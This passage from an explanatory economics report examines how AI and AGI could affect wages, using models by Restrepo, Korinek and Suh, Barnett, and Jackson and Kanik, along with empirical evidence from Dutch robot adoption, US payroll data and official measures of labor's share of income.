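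This also makes bond markets a poor guide to whether investors expect explosive growth. Andrews and Farboodi found in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that long-term yields on US government and corporate bonds typically fell after major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. Investors may not have expected explosive growth from those models, or they may have expected it and wanted safe assets anyway.

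### Market power

The theorem can hold even when competition is imperfect. If firms add the same percentage to their costs before and after an invention, the invention still lowers costs and wages still rise. Caselli and Manning show that the theorem also holds when developing a product has large fixed costs, provided that new firms can enter freely and fixed costs use labor and capital in the same proportions as running costs. Training an AI model may not meet the second condition.

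Wages can fall if technology makes markups rise. In the one-good example, suppose a single company controls the new method. It can pay $20 an hour, charge $1 and keep the 10 cents. Workers don't benefit, but the company can't push the wage below $20 while other firms can still hire people to use the old method. For the wage to fall, markups have to rise on goods made the old way too. This could happen if AI helped a few companies take over one market after another and shut out rivals. If firms everywhere kept 20 cents of each dollar, the new method would leave 30 cents for labor, and the wage would be $15.

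A monopoly confined to AI would thus mainly cause the average worker to miss out on a gain. With several kinds of workers, it can still seriously harm some of them, as in Athey and Scott Morton's model. Autor and Kausik make the same exception to their own argument, expecting wages to fall where market power is what reduces labor's share.

### Land, energy and other fixed inputs

The assumptions that returns to scale are constant and that labor is the only fixed input either both hold or both fail. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* notes that doubling all labor and capital might less than double output, because land and other natural resources would not double. Doubling labor and capital might also more than double output, since a larger economy allows more specialization.

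If land is scarce too, the theorem guarantees only that the owners of all the fixed inputs gain as a group. Suppose both methods in the example need land, and the boom in production raises rents by 10 cents per unit of output. Landowners then receive the whole gain and the wage stays at $20. If rents rise by 15 cents, the wage falls to $17.50, and going back to the old method wouldn't help because it also needs land.

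Caselli and Manning think it plausible that labor is the main fixed input today, but accept that another fixed input could become important, such as a rare earth needed to make robots. Energy is a less clear case because people can build more power plants, so a shortage may hold wages down for years but not permanently.

Advanced AI puts the most strain on the assumption that labor is in fixed supply. If a machine could do everything a person does, building one would amount to adding a worker, and firms would no longer have to bid against each other for people. Caselli and Manning accept that their theorem doesn't cover this case. They calculate that wages and prices would both fall to zero in a settled economy of that kind, but they leave open how an economy would get there.

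## Wages if AI can do all economically valuable work

Caselli and Manning's theorem doesn't cover AGI. Economists who have modeled wages under AGI reach conclusions that look incompatible. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) finds that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, shows wages rising and then collapsing. In an essay for Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett guesses that there is a two in three chance of wages falling below subsistence within a century.

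Labor's share of income falls toward zero in all three papers. They reach different conclusions about the level of wages mainly because they compare AGI with different starting points and treat different inputs as scarce.

### Bottleneck and supplementary work

Output in Restrepo's model comes from a long list of tasks, and either people or computers can do each one:

X = L + Q/α

Restrepo defines AGI as a state in which a finite amount of compute can replace a unit of human work on any task. Every task can then be automated, but one that requires a great deal of compute may be cheaper to leave to people. For physical work, he counts energy as part of compute. He includes therapy among the tasks that can be automated, arguing that enough extra compute could make up for the missing human touch. He also assumes that doubling the work on every task doubles output and that the supply of compute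 grows without limit.

Restrepo calls a task a bottleneck if output can't keep growing unless the amount of that task, or the value of an extra unit of it, also grows without limit. He thinks food, energy, logistics, science and national security are likely examples. He calls work supplementary if the economy can grow indefinitely while the amount of that work stays the same and its price stays bounded. Arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support and the work of judges may be supplementary, and he suspects academic economics may be too.

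Machines eventually do at least part of every bottleneck task. If only people did one of these tasks, growing compute would multiply all the other work while the amount of this task done stayed the same. Each extra unit of the task would become more valuable, until it was worth using compute to do it, however high α was. Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage doesn't prevent this, because a large enough trading partner makes both goods. People may continue to do all of some supplementary work, because its value never rises enough to justify the compute.

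### A small economy with AGI

Suppose 100 people produce houses, which have to be designed and built. Both tasks are bottlenecks, and hourly output in dollars is 40 × √(D × B), where D and B are the amounts of design and building work. Without computers, 50 people do each task, so output is $2,000 an hour and the wage is $20 an hour.

With AGI, one unit of compute can replace a designer and four units can replace a builder. As compute becomes plentiful, everyone moves into building, where each person saves four units of compute instead of one. Once the economy has more than 400 units, machines do some of the building too. A unit of compute then earns $10 an hour and a person earns $40, the price of the four units needed to replace a builder.

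| Units of compute | Output per hour | Hourly wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2,000 | $20 | 100% |
| 400 | $8,000 | $40 | 50% |
| 4,000 | $44,000 | $40 | 9% |
| 40,000 | $404,000 | $40 | 1% |

Output in the last three rows is 10 × (Q + 4 × 100). Before AGI, designing and building multiplied each other, so more design work made each builder more valuable. Now compute and people simply add up, and more compute does nothing for the wage. Restrepo derives the same form for any number of tasks and skills:

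Y = A × (Q + C₁H₁ + C₂H₂ + …)

The wage for each skill is A × C, where A is the output from one more unit of compute and C is the compute needed to replace one person with that skill in the most demanding task they can do. If only people do some supplementary work, it adds an amount to total output that doesn't grow with compute. That work pays less than A × C, because otherwise automating it would be cheaper.

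Labor's share of income therefore can't exceed people's share of the world's total computing power, where each person counts as the compute needed to replace their work. Restrepo illustrates this with estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, so eight billion brains would perform roughly 10²⁵ to 10²⁸. He cites 10⁵⁴ as a possible long-run figure for computers, which would make labor's share too small to measure.

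But the same figures suggest that this is some way off. Restrepo puts current computing capacity at 10²¹, up from 10¹⁸ in 2007 but still thousands to millions of times less than all human brains together. At that pace, computers would take roughly 20 to 40 years to match them. The brain comparison is also a rough guide to α. The date would come sooner if AI could do a lawyer's work with a thousandth of the operations in a lawyer's brain, and later if it needed more operations than the brain.

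### Higher wages than when?

Restrepo's proof that wages don't fall uses an imaginary "no-AGI zone". If AGI left workers as a group worse off, some of them could set up a zone without it and produce exactly what they did before. In a competitive economy, moving workers into the zone can't raise total output, so they must already produce, and earn, at least as much outside it. As in Caselli and Manning's theorem, the result applies to total wages, so workers with some skills may still earn less.

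In the housing example, the wage doubles only because replacing a builder takes more compute than replacing a designer. If one unit of compute could replace either, the wage would be $20, the same as without computers. People gain when they can specialize in tasks that take machines relatively more compute. If there are no such tasks, they neither gain nor lose.

The more serious problem is that the proof starts from a pre-AGI economy with no compute. In *Discussion*, a published comment on Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object that a gain in moving from no automation to full automation doesn't imply a gain in moving from today's partial automation to full automation.

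The housing example supports them. Suppose the economy has 4,000 units of compute and an AI that can design but not build. All 100 people build, output is about $25,300 an hour, and the wage is $126. If machines then learn to build, output rises to $44,000 and the wage falls to $40. That is still double the $20 workers earned before computers, but few would be reassured by that after losing two thirds of their pay.

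A no-AGI zone wouldn't restore the old $126 wage. To recreate the old economy, all 100 workers would together have to rent 4,000 units of compute, which now earn $40,000 an hour elsewhere, and the zone could produce only $25,300 an hour. The old wage depended on cheap compute. Before machines could build, compute cost about $3 a unit because nobody had a better use for all of it than designing, but now it costs $10.

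Restrepo accepts that wages can drop during the transition, and he describes two kinds. In the first, AI could already do every task but compute is scarce. The housing wage then starts at $20, rises to $40 as compute grows and stays there. In a version with several skills, workers whose tasks are being automated may earn less for a while, but total wages keep rising. In the second kind of transition, compute is plentiful and progress is limited by algorithms. Wages in tasks that still need people can climb very high and then fall suddenly when AI can do the last of them. The example with the $126 wage is of this kind, and the wage falls further the more compute the economy has built up by then.

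Thompson and colleagues also question whether people would be paid their marginal product if the owners of AI gained overwhelming political power. They point out, too, that growth may need inputs that neither people nor computers can make, such as rare earth minerals. Restrepo concedes that his proof fails in that case, because a no-AGI zone would have to compete with the AGI economy for those inputs. He expects the harm to be limited, since AGI would help expand supplies of land and energy. If it did not, only the combined income from labor and the other scarce inputs would be sure to rise, as in Caselli and Manning's theorem.

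### If one essential task stays human

Labor's share collapses only if machines can do every bottleneck task. If they could never build houses, labor in the example would keep half of all income forever. The wage would rise from $126 with 4,000 units of compute to $400 with 40,000.

Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks people find easy, such as walking or handling objects, take machines far more computation than tasks people find hard, such as mathematics. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) gives a numerical example in which replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much compute as replacing an hour of mental work. In that example, machines take over the mental work after about 12 years and the physical work after about 92, and wages make up about half of all income in between.

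This long delay depends on the assumption that compute grows by only 22% a year. If compute doubled every 18 months, the ten-millionfold gap would close in about 35 years instead of 80. Bara also describes Restrepo as assuming that every task requires the same amount of compute, but Restrepo lets the amount vary by task. The economy's long-run outcome changes only if some tasks require infinite compute or if compute is permanently limited.

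Customers' taste for human work may keep athletes employed. But Thompson and colleagues show that output could grow without limit even if machines never did such work, provided they could do enough of the rest. Professional sport can therefore survive even if labor's share of a growing economy falls. Labor would keep a steady share only if the human work were a bottleneck to growth.

People can also keep doing some tasks for a long time because automating them is too expensive. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that, for jobs computer vision could already do, people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. The cost of achieving a given AI benchmark score has been falling much faster than that, as noted earlier, but it doesn't include the cost of fitting a system into a particular workplace.

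### The race between automation and investment

Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them. A frontier, which moves as technology improves, separates the tasks that machines can do from those that still need people. A unit of capital can replace a unit of labor in any task behind the frontier but can't do tasks beyond it. Tasks are gross complements, so a shortfall in any one of them holds down total output.

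When machines become able to do another task, plentiful machines replace scarce workers in it, which raises output and tends to raise wages. The displaced workers crowd into the remaining human tasks, which tends to lower wages. The first effect is stronger early on and the second is stronger later, so with a fixed amount of capital, wages rise and then fall.

Wages can fall well before full automation. With ten units of capital for each unit of labor, workers stay scarce until machines can do ten elevenths (91%) of all tasks. After that, there are too few human-only tasks to employ everyone, so some people have to do the same tasks as machines, and everyone earns what a machine earns. In one illustration in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, wages rise steeply until machines can do about 83% of tasks and then drop by about 85%.

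Building more machines delays this by making labor scarce again. Suppose there are always some tasks machines can't do, but their share of all tasks shrinks at a steady rate. With the values Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, capital grows at 18% a year in the long run, and their formulas give the following wage growth.

| Yearly shrinkage of the human-only share | Long-run wage growth per year |
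|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 12% | 12% |
| 15% | 6% |
| More than 18% | None, after a fall to what a machine earns |

Up to 9%, faster automation is good for wages, because there is enough capital to equip every newly automated task. Beyond 9%, investment can't keep up. Between 9% and 18%, wages still rise but more slowly than output, so labor's share heads toward zero. (The paper has the share going to one in this range, which is inconsistent with its own growth rates.)

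If human abilities have a ceiling, as the finite size of the brain suggests, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse no matter how much people save. Korinek and Suh simulate AGI arriving after 20 years and after 5. In the 20-year scenario, wages rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete. In the 5-year scenario, they collapse after about three years and stay at that level, while output grows at 18% a year. In another simulation, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of tasks that are difficult to automate. Wages also collapse in this scenario, but begin to recover around the ninth year as investment catches up.

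These collapses are consistent with Restrepo's result. With Korinek and Suh's starting values, the wage falls 64%, from about 1.40 in the model's units to 0.50, which is also what people would earn in this economy if they had no machines. The wage therefore falls to the minimum that Restrepo's result guarantees, but not below it. It doesn't stay above that minimum because machines in this model are equally good at every task, which leaves people nothing to specialize in.

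A government could avoid the collapse in wages by slowing automation. In the 20-year scenario, a planner who wanted the fastest wage growth would start doing so in year 14, and wages would then keep rising exponentially. This would reduce output only slightly at first, but eventually the economy would give up almost all of the output it could have had.

The simulations treat saving as the choice of one representative household, so they can't show who pays for the machines. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, separate workers' savings from owners' savings. Early in the transition, workers' savings help to finance automation, and very rapid automation can undermine itself by cutting the wages that those savings come from. Later, the income from machines is enough to pay for more machines, so automation no longer depends on workers' savings.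 They also find that total labor income can shrink near full automation because there are fewer jobs, while average pay in the remaining jobs holds steady or rises. The average wage could therefore stay high even if very few people earned a wage.

### When AI workers multiply faster than everything else

Writing for Epoch AI, Barnett starts from diminishing returns: each added worker, human or AI, contributes less than the last unless other inputs grow too. He expects the number of AI workers to grow faster than ordinary capital. The world's supply of compute doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railroad network would be a huge undertaking.

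He uses the Cobb-Douglas formula, in which each input earns a fixed share of income. Take an economy where work earns 60%, capital 30% and land 10%:

Y = T × L^0.6 × K^0.3 × W^0.1

T is the level of technology, L is the number of workers, including AIs, K is ordinary capital and W is land. The wage is the marginal product of L, which is 0.6 × Y/L. Suppose the wage starts at $50,000 a year and AI then makes the workforce 100 times larger.

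| What else changes | Yearly wage |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $7,900 |
| Capital grows tenfold | $15,800 |
| Capital grows 100-fold | $31,500 |
| Capital grows 100-fold and technology doubles | $63,100 |

In every row, work still earns 60% of income, but people are only 1% of the workforce, so they receive 0.6%.

Most of the wage loss in the first row comes from a shortage of capital, which investment can fix. The loss that remains in the third row comes from land and looks modest. AI and capital would have to multiply about a hundred-trillionfold before the wage fell to $2,000. But these wages are measured in average goods, and food needs land. When the workforce and capital both grow 100-fold, output grows 63-fold, and so does the rent on each acre. If an acre rented for $200 a year before this growth, the amount of land a worker's wage could rent would fall from 250 acres to 2.5.

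Better technology doesn't change the 2.5 acres the worker can afford, because doubling T doubles both the wage and the rent. It can still keep her from going hungry if it grows more food on each acre or makes food that needs hardly any land, but it would have to keep doing so for as long as AI went on bidding for the same land. The formula also fixes land's share at 10%. If other inputs are poor substitutes for land, landowners' share will rise and wages will fall faster than in the table.

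In the preindustrial economies that Thomas Malthus described, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because hunger shrank the population and made labor scarcer. Barnett points out that AI removes this floor, since wages could fall as low as the cost of running an AI, which may be less than the cost of feeding a person.

AI has to be a close substitute for people to lower their pay, though not a perfect one. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* gives two thresholds for an economy whose stock of ordinary capital is fixed. More AI lowers labor's share of income if the elasticity of substitution between AI and labor is above one, but it lowers the wage only if the elasticity is above 1/α, where α is the share of income going to ordinary capital. If α is a third, the wage falls only if the elasticity is above three. AI that can do everything a person can would have an elasticity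 well above both thresholds.

### How better technology could keep wages up

Barnett takes seriously the possibility that technology will improve fast enough to keep wages from falling. AGI could speed up research and construction, and innovation outran population growth for two centuries after the Industrial Revolution. In the Cobb-Douglas example, if capital and the workforce, counting AIs, both double every year, technology has to improve by about 7% a year to keep the wage from falling. If the workforce doubles but capital grows by only 10% a year, technology has to improve by about 28% a year. Either rate would be extraordinary by past standards, but so would a workforce that doubles every year.

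Wages can also rise in the other two models if machines do research as well. In Korinek and Suh's model, technology then improves faster and faster, and the wage rises with it even after labor is no longer scarce. In one version of Restrepo's model, compute does science, and the level of technology multiplies both output and the pay of production workers. In the housing economy, doubling the level of technology would raise the wage from $40 to $80 and leave labor's share unchanged. However, his assumptions rule out explosive growth, because ideas get harder to find and growth depends on how fast compute grows.

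Barnett is pessimistic about wages in the long run because he thinks innovation must eventually stop. If productivity grew 1% a year for 30,000 years, output per unit of input would increase by a factor of about 10¹²⁹, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This is a good argument that wages can't rise forever while the number of AI workers keeps growing. It is weaker support for his odds over a century, since 1% annual growth for 100 years multiplies productivity by only 2.7. The limits would matter that soon only if AGI made most of the possible discoveries in a few decades, and wages would probably rise a great deal during those decades.

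He also puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence by 2045 at one in three. Both figures are his guesses, not results of the model. They allow for laws that protect human workers, customers who prefer people, and a period when people don't trust AI to manage things. They cover only wages, not living standards, which also depend on other income.

### The assumption that changes the answer

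Changing a few assumptions turns one model into another. If we remove land from Barnett's formula and let capital grow as fast as the number of AI workers, the wage stays at $50,000 however many AIs there are, just as more compute doesn't change the wage in Restrepo's economy. If we start Restrepo's economy from partial automation, as in the housing example, wages collapse as Korinek and Suh describe.

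Korinek and Suh's model comes close to Barnett's when they add a fixed input, minerals that account for 10% of income. They keep the slow automation that, without this input, lets wages rise forever. In this version, wages peak after about 10 years and labor stops being scarce after about 25, even though some tasks always need people. In the long run, a person earns what it would cost to rent a machine that does the same work. With their values, the yearly rent is 14% of the machine's price, or $7,000 for a $50,000 machine. Without the minerals, the machine and the worker would each earn $25,000 a year.

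In all of these models, the wage can't exceed the cost of the machines that could replace a worker. The economy can keep adding machines but not people, so labor's share of income falls whether the wage ends up at $7,000 or $63,100. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a survey of this literature, also finds that labor's share falls. It finds that wages could rise or fall, depending on returns to scale, the importance of natural resources and the direction of technical change.

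## Which workers gain and lose while automation is partial

While AI can do only part of the economy's work, it competes with some people and makes other people's work more valuable. The average wage doesn't show this difference. If everyone starts on the same pay, and then two thirds of workers lose 10% while the rest gain 30%, the average rises by about 3% although most people are worse off. Job losses can also raise the average. Three workers who earn $10, $20 and $30 an hour average $20, but if the lowest-paid worker loses his job, the other two average $25.

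### Three kinds of worker

In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, Jackson and Kanik sort workers by their role in production rather than by skill. In their model, one sector builds AI and the other makes final goods, meaning everything people consume. Substitutable workers, such as translators and routine coders, do final-goods work that AI can do equally well, though they can also help build AI. Complementary workers, such as machine-learning engineers, build AI and are also useful to other firms. Final-goods workers, such as nurses and teachers, neither build AI nor compete with it. The model has no capital, so under competition total wages equal total output.

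In the model, the effect on workers depends on AI productivity, which is how much AI a given team of workers can build. Below a first threshold, AI costs more than the workers it could replace, so nobody builds any. Above it, final-goods firms use both AI and substitutable workers. They would switch entirely to whichever was cheaper, so the two must cost the same, and substitutable workers' wages fall as AI gets cheaper. Nobody becomes unemployed, because substitutable workers gradually move into the AI sector, where they help train and check AI systems. By a second threshold, all of them have moved, and above it their wages rise with output.

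The three wages are:

w_S = Y × (a_S − bE)/L_S

w_C = Y × (a_C + bE)/L_C

w_F = Y × a_F/L_F

Y is output, and S, C and F stand for substitutable, complementary and final-goods workers. Each a is a group's share of income before AI, and each L is the number of people in the group. E is spending on AI as a share of output, and b is the fraction of the cost of building AI that goes to complementary workers. As E grows, a share bE of output moves from substitutable workers to complementary workers. Final-goods workers keep the same share of output, which grows.

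Suppose the three groups are equally large, everyone earns $20 an hour before AI, and half the cost of building AI is wages for substitutable workers while the other half is wages for complementary workers. The thresholds are then 2 and about 3.46, and the equations give the following wages.

| AI productivity | Output | Substitutable | Complementary | Final-goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 | 100 | $20.00 | $20.00 | $20.00 |
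| 3 | 105 | $13.00 | $29.20 | $21.10 |
| 3.46 | 110 | $11.00 | $33.00 | $22.00 |
| 20.8 | 200 | $20.00 | $60.00 | $40.00 |

When AI productivity reaches 3, the average wage is 5% higher, but a third of workers earn 35% less. Output grows little because the gain depends on how much the economy spends on AI. When that spending is 10% of output, a 1% rise in AI productivity raises output by about 0.1%. At the first threshold, the spending starts from zero. Substitutable workers' wages start to recover after the second threshold, but they don't return to $20 until output has doubled.

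Even this slow recovery happens only if AI companies need substitutable workers. If only complementary workers can build AI, the transition never ends and the substitutable wage keeps falling. The wage gap also widens without limit if AI can do the substitutable workers' part in building more AI. With the same numbers, output would then triple by the time AI productivity reached 20.8, but the substitutable wage would be about $1.10. AI companies already use their models to write code and do research, so this second case may be closer to what is happening.

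Retraining helps the people who retrain but doesn't narrow the wage gap between workers who complement AI and workers who compete with it. During the transition, the ratio of the two groups' wages depends only on the technology, not on how many people are in each group. When more people become engineers, building AI gets cheaper, which lowers the pay of those who still compete with it.

Jackson and Kanik point out that the same reasoning applies to any scarce input that AI needs, such as chips, energy or land. This affects how to read the table, because AI companies spend heavily on data centers that employ few people. Much of the gain that goes to engineers in the model may in practice go to the owners of chips, energy, land and other scarce inputs.

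### Two tax paths, and a monopoly

Since total output grows, taxes on the winners could leave everyone better off. To show how large those taxes would need to be, Jackson and Kanik drop the final-goods workers, whose pay follows output. Suppose the two remaining groups are the same size and contribute equally to producing final goods, and that only complementary workers can build AI. The first threshold is then 1. At AI productivity A, substitutable workers earn $20/√A and complementary workers earn $20 × √A. A government could aim to keep substitutable workers at their original $20, or to give both groups the same income.

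| AI productivity | Substitutable wage before transfers | Complementary wage before tax | Tax rate to guarantee $20 | Tax rate for equal incomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20.00 | $20 | 0% | 0% |
| 2.25 | $13.33 | $30 | 22% | 28% |
| 4 | $10.00 | $40 | 25% | 38% |
| 9 | $6.67 | $60 | 22% | 44% |
| 100 | $2.00 | $200 | 9% | 50% |

Complementary workers pay both taxes. The tax needed to ensure that nobody loses peaks at 25% and then falls, because the shortfall can never exceed $20 while the pay of AI's builders keeps growing. The tax needed to give everyone equal shares keeps rising toward 50%, because the gap between the two wages keeps widening. The model understates the cost of both policies, since people in it work the same hours however heavily they are taxed.

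If a single company produces all the AI, it sells less at a higher price than competing companies would. It also hires fewer engineers, partly to hold down their pay. When AI productivity is 4, the two cases compare as follows, with amounts per hour for one worker of each kind.

| | Competition | Monopoly |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutable wage | $10.00 | $13.90 |
| Complementary wage | $40.00 | $28.80 |
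| Monopoly profit | $0 | $4.70 |
| Total | $50.00 | $47.40 |

Under a monopoly, AI spreads more slowly and wages diverge less, but there is less to share. The substitutable worker earns $6.10 less than the old wage, and even a tax that took nearly all of the monopolist's profit wouldn't cover the gap. In a simulation by Jackson and Kanik, profits are large enough to cover it only once AI productivity passes about 5.9. Until then, the government also has to tax the engineers. If the engineers paid the whole $6.10, they would keep $22.70, compared with $30 if AI companies competed and the engineers paid to guarantee the same old wage. Both groups can therefore do better under competition if the transfers happen, but without transfers, substitutable workers are better off under the monopoly.

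### When firms lay off one another's customers

In Jackson and Kanik's model, people spend all their income within the economy, so money that one group loses becomes another group's spending. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, study an industry where some of that spending disappears. They conclude that competing firms would then automate more than is good even for their owners.

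Suppose a worker costs a firm $100 a day and AI can do the job for $30, saving the firm $70. A worker who loses the job gets $30 a day from other work or benefits, so her income falls by $70. She would have spent $35 of that $70 on the industry's products. Suppose also that installing AI costs almost nothing for the job that is easiest to automate and $100 a day for the hardest.

If the industry has seven equal firms, they split the $35 of lost sales, so the firm that replaced the worker loses only $5. It keeps automating until the next installation would cost $65, having automated 65% of its jobs. If all seven decided together, they would take the full $35 loss into account and stop at 35%. In general, each firm automates a fraction (s − ℓ/N)/k of its jobs, while the fraction that maximizes their combined profit is (s − ℓ)/k. Here s is the saving per job, ℓ is the lost spending, N is the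 number of firms and k is the installation cost of the hardest job.

| Number of firms | Jobs automated | Gain in profit per original job | Workers' income per original job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | $6.10 | $75.50 |
| 2 | 53% | $4.60 | $63.30 |
| 7 | 65% | $1.60 | $54.50 |
| Very many | 70% | $0 | $51.00 |

More competition makes excess automation worse, because each firm bears a smaller share of the damage it causes. Firms that foresee the damage still automate, because automating is profitable for each of them whatever its rivals do. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend taxing each automated job by the amount of damage it does to rivals, which would be $30 with seven firms.

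The main version of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. With seven firms, automation falls from 65% to 61% if owners spend half of their profits there, and to 48% if they spend nine tenths. Automation stays above 35% in both cases partly because, in the model, none of what firms pay for AI and its installation returns as extra spending, even though it is income for somebody.

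Prices also fall in the model until buyers take everything the firms make, so some of the revenue that firms lose is money their customers save. When discussing more productive AI, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that measuring gains in money understates what people can consume. Workers as a group still lose, because their income falls by a larger percentage than prices do.

The main objection to the paper is that spending shifts instead of disappearing. An owner who has no use for more fast food may buy a boat or invest in a data center, and either purchase pays somebody. If owners save the money instead, interest rates fall until others borrow and spend it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept this for an economy without frictions, but they answer that a fast-food chain can't quickly start building boats, and that spending does disappear if interest rates are already near zero or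 if displaced workers can't borrow.

The point about fast food explains why some firms lose business to others, but not why total spending would fall. The point about interest rates is stronger, but it applies to particular conditions, such as a deep recession, rather than to competition in general. As an early sign of weak demand, the paper cites American data for the first quarter of 2026, when business investment overtook consumer spending as the largest contributor to growth. The data fit the reply equally well, since spending may have moved from shops to data centers.

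Excess automation also disappears once AI is so cheap that firms acting together would automate every job. The remaining problem is then who receives the income.

### What robots did to Dutch workers

Factories offer the best evidence on how one technology affects different workers in the same firm. *Robots and Workers* (Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen, 2025) links Dutch tax records for 2009 to 2020 with trade records that show which industrial firms imported robots. Only 218 of almost 47,000 firms adopted them, but those firms were large and employed about 7% of the workers.

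The researchers looked at how pay changed when a firm adopted robots, allowing for other changes in its industry and municipality that year. One comparison was between blue-collar workers in routine jobs, about a tenth of the total, and everyone else.

| Effect of robots on hourly pay | Same firms over time | Same people over time |
|---|---|---|
| All workers | +2.3% | +1.6% |
| Routine blue-collar workers | −5.4% | −0.8% |
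| Other workers | +3.4% | +1.5% |

Average pay rose while routine workers' pay fell, although their loss is much smaller in the second column. That column is a better guide to what happened to a particular person, because robot-adopting firms already employed people with unusually high earning potential in the jobs that robots didn't do. This makes the gap in the first column look larger. The 0.8% loss is too small to distinguish from zero, but the evidence that routine workers fell behind their colleagues is clearer. Within the same firm and year, robots lowered routine workers' pay by 2.3% and their chance of staying in work by about 1.2 percentage points, relative to other workers. Job losses might have been greater in a country with weaker protection against dismissal.

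Firms that adopted robots raised their output by about 15% and hours worked by about 4%, while labor's share of what they produced fell by almost 5 percentage points. Rival firms without robots cut hours by 6% where adopters' share of industry sales was one standard deviation higher. Job growth at adopters is therefore poor evidence that robots create jobs overall.

Like robots, AI could probably raise one worker's pay and lower a colleague's, and firms that adopt it could grow at the expense of firms that don't. The size of these effects is much less likely to carry over. Robots competed with about a tenth of these workers and the rest stood to gain, whereas AI could compete with far more of them, including office staff who gained from robots. The Netherlands also had time to adjust because robots spread over decades, from 12 per 10,000 industrial workers in 1993 to 209 in 2020. And since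 Acemoglu and colleagues compare firms with one another, they can't detect changes that affect every firm, such as cheaper goods or a nationwide fall in wages.

### Hiring and pay in jobs exposed to generative AI

The most detailed American evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used its data to follow a fixed set of firms with 3.5 to 5 million employees from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks language models could do or help with.

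They found no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6% after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by 10% in the less exposed ones. Their employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones. The gap was 15% a year earlier. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers.

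Most of the gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people rather than from more of them leaving. The gap is concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where they mainly use it as an aid. Base pay has hardly changed, whereas in Jackson and Kanik's model everyone keeps working and only wages adjust. The losers here include people whom firms never hired, and an occupation's average pay doesn't count them.

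Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. Some differences between exposed and other occupations predate ChatGPT, and the gap shrinks when they account for each occupation's education requirements. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, checked the pattern against public data. They compared young workers with older ones, and exposed industries with others. On this relative measure, young people's employment in exposed industries had fallen by about 16% by the end of 2025. But it had also fallen by 15 to 18% after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, long before generative AI. In a household survey, the drop was 12% by one method and 2% by another, and the smaller figure could not be distinguished from zero.

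The earlier falls show that exposed industries can lose young workers for reasons other than AI. The recent fall is still unusual because older workers' employment in these industries held up, whereas it fell after both recessions. The relative fall among young workers is also larger than is typical outside a downturn.

Evidence from other countries and from individual firms is mixed. In France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since the end of 2022. Fewer contracts were ending too, and total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment elsewhere. Meng and Chen cite Danish research that found no decline in early careers linked to a workplace's adoption of AI. They also cite one study in which firms that adopted AI slowed junior hiring, and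 another in which firms that adopted the coding assistant Copilot hired more junior software engineers.

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a report from the investment firm Apollo, finds the reverse of the ADP pattern. It reports a "6.7% decline in real wage growth" after 2023 in heavily exposed occupations and no detectable effect on employment. The decline was 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter of workers and 24.3% for service workers, while top earners saw no significant change. The report compared 321 American occupations from 2015 to 2025 and measured exposure by how people used Anthropic's model Claude.

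A fall of 24.3% in about two years would be enormous if it referred to the level of pay, and hard to reconcile with payroll records that show base pay barely changing. A change in who holds the jobs can't easily explain it either, because hiring fewer low-paid beginners should raise an occupation's average pay. The ADP result has more support so far, since public data and the French study also point to weaker employment or hiring among young people. But payroll records can't show what young people earn if nobody hires them as programmers.

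## What has happened to labor's share of income so far

According to national statistics, labor's share of income in the United States is at or near its lowest level on record. Most of the fall came before generative AI, and the size of the fall depends on how economists define income and pay. Studies of jobs exposed to AI can't measure labor's share of all income because they only compare groups of workers.

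### Two official measures

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) divides the pay and benefits of people who work in nonfarm business by the value of what those businesses produce. This measure excludes government, nonprofits, households and farms, and covers about three quarters of the economy (Giandrea and Sprague 2017, *Estimating the US labor share*). The Commerce Department instead divides employees' pay and benefits by gross domestic income, which is all the income from production in the country. That total includes income from housing, even the rent that homeowners would pay if they rented their own homes. Housing generates almost no wages, so including it lowers labor's share.

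The two agencies also treat the self-employed differently. Suppose a plumber with her own business works 2,000 hours a year and earns $90,000 after expenses. Part of this is pay for her work and part is a return on her van and tools, but her accounts don't separate the two. The BLS assumes an hour of her time is worth what the average employee in her sector receives. If that is $35, the BLS counts $70,000 as labor income and $20,000 as capital income. In a bad year when she earns $60,000, it still counts $70,000 as labor income, so her capital income is minus $10,000. The Commerce Department's measure counts none of her income as labor income in either year.

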